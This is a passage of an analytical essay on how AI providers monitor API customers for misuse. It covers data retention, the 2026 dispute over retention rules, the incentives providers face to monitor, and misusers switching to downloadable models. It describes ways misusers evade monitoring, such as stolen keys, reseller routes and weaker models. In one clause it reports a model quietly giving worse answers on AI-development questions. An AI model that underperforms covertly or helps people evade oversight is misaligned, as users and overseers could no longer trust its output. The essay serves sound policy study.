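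Under zero data retention (ZDR), there may be no evidence to review. The provider has a run of high scores and the customer has its own logs, which it could have edited, so each side would have to trust the other's account.

A provider could solve part of this problem by keeping a digital fingerprint of each flagged prompt. It would compute the fingerprint from the text and a secret random number, give the customer the number, and delete the text and its copy of the number. On appeal, the customer would submit the prompt and the number, and the provider would check that they produced the same fingerprint. Changing a single word would produce a different one. The provider could ask for particular flagged prompts, so the customer couldn't submit only the harmless ones. Whether a provider that promises zero retention may keep fingerprints would depend on the contract.

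This would help a bank whose authorised security tests had set off the classifier. It would help less if someone had stolen the bank's key, because the thief's requests would not have passed through the bank's software and the bank would have no copy to submit. A front company could say the same about its own requests. To tell a real theft from a false claim, the provider would have to look at network addresses, when the customer reported the theft, and whether the suspicious requests stopped once the key was cancelled.

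A provider that can't read the evidence can at least choose penalties it can easily reverse. It could suspend one API key while the customer investigates and leave the rest of the account working. A legitimate customer, such as a bank, could replace the key the same day, and anyone who had stolen the old key would have to steal another. A front company would lose little because it could also replace its key, so the provider would still need a heavier penalty for customers whose new keys soon produced the same alerts.

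## How customers and misusers react to monitoring

Honest customers can leave too when a provider monitors more closely. In June 2026 Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using its best models, and over the following months companies refused the models, bargained over the terms or looked at alternatives. Their reactions are probably the best available evidence of how much business a provider loses by monitoring.

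### June to November 2026

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June, the day the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned corporate buyers that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated, and that they could not opt out.

By 10 June Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that the company worried staff would share confidential information with the model and told them to use Microsoft's alternatives. Yet Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was offering the same model to its business customers. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a customer's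 administrator had to switch the model on, and Microsoft warned that the model's provider would control any stored data.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, health-care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. AI companies must not see those questions, because a model's correct answers are not evidence of reasoning if it was trained on them.

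In a passage that Axios quoted, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The report covers events up to 15 July, five weeks after the launch, so Anthropic presumably had some sales figures by then. thezvi mentions in passing that Fable 5 had relatively low adoption.

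OpenAI made its rival offer on 19 August, when it previewed customer-held monitoring as a way to keep ZDR for its frontier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that *The Wall Street Journal* saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and that Microsoft was among the early testers.

The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed on X that Anthropic would move its monitoring to infrastructure that customers control. Douglas said that Anthropic had been developing the system with more than 100 customers, The Stack reported, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* says the work had gone on for months. OpenAI's offer therefore can't explain the design, though it may have led Anthropic to announce it sooner or to be more generous in the meantime.

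Anthropic formally announced the change on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1, and gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models until the new system was ready. The public beta began in November, Bonifacic reported on the 23rd.

### Does anyone have to keep a copy?

A system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some data, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told reporters in remarks published by CBINEWS. Keeping only classifier scores limits detection to what the provider thought to look for. Keeping the text also helps to clear innocent customers, and Forrester lists fewer false alarms among Anthropic's reasons for the rule.

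All this is a reason to keep a record somewhere. The provider itself needs to hold it mainly when the customer may be a front company. By moving the records to approved customers, Anthropic in effect assumed that few of them are front companies.

Customers had good reason to object even if they trusted Anthropic. If a law firm has promised a client that no outsider will hold the client's papers, the firm can't waive that promise on the client's behalf. Once a copy exists, a hacker can steal it or a court can demand it, and a court order can override a promise to delete it after 30 days. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the court in *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never had their data.

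The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers personal data and allows a company to pass that data to an outside processor under a suitable contract. This weakens Willing's broad objection that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web seems more accurate in calling provider-side retention "awkward to sign off".

Other critics object even to customer-held monitoring. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, argued that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud doesn't restore zero retention. A company that used to keep nothing would have to keep 30 days of text, and its opponents in a lawsuit could ask for it. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two providers' plans, neither provider had addressed whether somebody suing the AI provider could also obtain those records.

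The provider's program also reads everything in the store, and the provider decides what the program looks for. Neither company had disclosed its criteria for an "unsafe" conversation at that point. Even a label can reveal information. If a defence lawyer's conversations set off a severe alert for weapons, OpenAI learns something about the lawyer's client without reading them. However, customers with ZDR had already accepted that a classifier would read every request. The new systems add a memory, so objections to automated reading itself apply to ordinary ZDR too.

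### How much monitoring customers accepted

Large customers seem willing to accept automated monitoring across requests if they hold the records. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo calls the system "exactly what we asked for". Another partner says the safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it couldn't before, and Pogorelec quotes similar praise from an engineer at Cisco. But Anthropic chose which statements to publish in September, and those customers were praising a system still months from its public beta.

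It's much harder to say how many sales Anthropic lost because of the original rule, because customers had other reasons to be unhappy. Fable 5 was expensive, though it cost less than half as much as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. It sometimes passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and it had quietly given worse answers to questions about AI development. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that founders had moved spending to much cheaper downloadable models. Some feared that Anthropic would compete with them, after it launched a rival in April to its partner Figma's design software.

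The September change doesn't show the effect of the rule alone either, because Anthropic presented it as a response to complaints about price, retention and safeguards together. Microsoft may have had commercial as well as legal reasons for its caution in June, since it sells competing AI products and hosts OpenAI's models.

Anthropic could separate these causes by comparing its sales to businesses with and without ZDR. The rule changed nothing for businesses without ZDR, whose text Anthropic already stored, while the price and the quarrel over design software affected everyone. Suppose 45 per cent of ordinary business customers and 40 per cent of ZDR customers had taken up the previous top model within two months, and the figures for Fable 5 were 40 and 15 per cent. The gap between the groups would have grown from 5 percentage points to 25, so the rule would have reduced adoption among ZDR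 customers by about 20 points.

The temporary ZDR should then have closed most of that gap among eligible customers. When it ends, they will have to accept customer-held monitoring or leave, and the number who leave will be a fair measure of how much they mind the monitoring.

### When one provider monitors alone

Anthropic's worry about competitors who "do not follow" is a standard problem in economics. The provider that monitors more strictly loses sales, while everyone shares the benefit of less misuse.

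Two hypothetical providers, A and B, have similar models. If only one monitors strictly, it loses $30 million a year in profit to the other. Each provider's monitoring prevents harm that would have cost A and B $10 million each, for example through a scandal that damaged trust in both. If both monitor strictly, neither takes customers from the other, but each loses $5 million because some customers stop using both. The table shows each provider's yearly gain or loss compared with neither monitoring strictly.

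| | B monitors strictly | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A monitors strictly | A +$15m, B +$15m | A −$20m, B +$40m |
| A does not | A +$40m, B −$20m | A $0, B $0 |

Provider A earns more by not monitoring, whatever provider B does, and the same is true of B. So neither monitors, although both would be $15 million better off if both did. If misusers also move from the strict provider to the lax one, being the only provider to monitor prevents less harm and becomes even less attractive.

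The 2026 dispute went better than this table predicts. OpenAI could have attracted customers by offering no cross-request monitoring, but it offered a less intrusive kind, and Anthropic was already building something similar. Suppose customer-held records cut the sales a provider loses by monitoring alone from $30 million to $5 million, and the loss when both monitor from $5 million to $1 million. Monitoring would then be worthwhile for each provider whatever the other did, provided the customer-held system prevented more than 60 per cent of the harm that the strict one prevents. Nobody has published figures that would show whether it does.

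#### Would common rules help?

In the original table, a fine of more than $25 million a year for failing to monitor would make monitoring the better choice for both providers. But if a law passed in June had required providers to keep 30 days of text on their own machines, it would have prohibited the design that customers accepted in September. A rule could instead require each provider to detect a given share of staged misuse campaigns and let the provider decide where to keep the records.

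Providers could also agree on a monitoring standard among themselves. Because they compete year after year, each could threaten to stop monitoring if the other did. A provider that dropped out would gain an extra $25 million in the first year but lose $15 million in every later year, so one that expects to stay in the market for long would lose money overall. However, competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on what they offer customers.

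Large customers could also set a standard. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an organisation whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and keys, and on when a person may look at the data. If the banks demanded the same monitoring from every provider, no provider could win their business by monitoring less. But banks mainly want to protect their own data and catch people who steal from them, so they have less reason to pay for detecting scams against strangers.

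Neither a law nor a standard would bind everyone. If A and B both monitored, and each lost $20 million in profit as customers moved to providers outside the rule or to their own machines, the two companies would gain nothing from monitoring.

#### Customers who run their own models

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that more companies were turning to downloadable models because they wanted guaranteed control of their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* suggests that Microsoft's unease in June was not unusual.

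When a company switches to running a downloaded model on its own computers, no provider monitors its use. If one of its programmers then uses the model for fraud, only the employer could notice. Strict monitoring that pushes companies to switch can therefore lower the share of misuse that anyone monitors.

A monitor that detects a somewhat smaller share of misuse can still catch as much overall if customers are more willing to accept it. For example, a provider-held system might catch 30 per cent of the misuse campaigns it monitors but drive a fifth of customers, who account for a fifth of the misuse, to use models of their own. It would then catch 24 per cent of the original total. A customer-held system that caught only 25 per cent but drove away 2 per cent of customers, and the same share of misuse, would catch 24.5 per cent.

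### What misusers can use instead

Misusers can download models too, and how this affects deterrence depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. Suppose the best downloadable model is three months behind overall and six months behind in hacking.

A misuser who switched from the best closed model to a downloadable one in early December would then have roughly the capabilities that paying customers had in early September, or in early June for hacking. According to Forrester, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April as a model too dangerous to release. If a six-month gap also applied to restricted models, downloadable models would match Mythos Preview in October.

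A downloadable model is also less convenient. Running a large model requires buying costly hardware or renting machines, and somebody has to set it up. A thief using a bank's key has none of these expenses, because the bank pays the bill.

How much displacement matters also depends on what the misuser wants to do. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Misuse | Would a model some months behind be good enough? | What deterrence on the best closed models achieves |
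|---|---|---|
| Scam letters and fake news | Yes, easily | Very little, since the misuser carries on elsewhere |
| Breaking into poorly defended networks | Usually | Slower or more expensive attacks |
| Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software | Often not | Time for defenders to find and fix the flaws |
| Help with a biological weapon | Only once a downloadable model is capable enough | A delay, which can't be regained once such a model is out |
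| Copying the closed model itself | No | A real loss for the copier, unless another route stays open |

A six-month delay can be valuable against hacking if defenders use the time to repair flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw on the day of its release, and defenders using the model take 60 days to find and repair it. An attacker who has to wait six months for an equivalent downloadable model gets it about four months after the repair, while an attacker with a stolen key could exploit the flaw on the first day. But if the software's users take a year to install the repair, the delay protects them only until the downloadable model appears.

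Deterring misuse of the best models achieves much less against fraud, because older models already write convincing letters. A provider still has reason to ban fraudsters, who may lose a few hours or a reliable tool, but it shouldn't count each one who leaves as a fraud prevented.

### Have misusers switched?

In the clearest cases of switching, people found another way to reach the same models. The chikungunya researchers kept using Claude through ZDR partners after Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, and the companies that copy US models reroute their traffic automatically when a provider blocks them. An operator in Kenya banned by OpenAI also used Claude, though the published account doesn't establish that the ban was the reason.

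The bird flu researcher, by contrast, settled for two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic's retention rule could also lead misusers to use weaker models, since a misuser with ZDR can avoid the rule by switching from Fable to a model it doesn't cover. This might help explain why Fable and Mythos are almost absent from Anthropic's September report, although many of the misusers in the report had no chance to choose Fable 5 because it came out after most of the reporting period had passed.

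None of these cases shows a misuser leaving for a downloadable model, but such moves could be common and still go unseen, because a provider that bans an account can't see what its owner does on a private computer. The September report does show that many misusers were still using Claude when they could have downloaded another model. For them, the convenience or quality of a closed model was apparently worth the risk of a ban, or the risk was too small to matter.

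Researchers can learn more from influence campaigns, because their output is public. After Anthropic closed the account behind the 70 invented French news websites, researchers could have counted the articles the sites published each week. If output fell from 100 articles to 90, the operator probably had a good substitute. If it fell to 20 and stayed there for months, the ban achieved most of what Anthropic hoped. The researchers would also need to follow similar sites whose operators had kept their accounts for comparison, since a campaign can wind down because an election ended or a client stopped paying.

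Hacking leaves fewer public traces, but investigators who recover an attacker's tools can sometimes tell which model they were built to call. If a group's tools called a closed model in one attack and, after a ban, a downloaded model in the next, that would be direct evidence of displacement. Comparing the two attacks would also show whether the weaker downloaded model had slowed the group.
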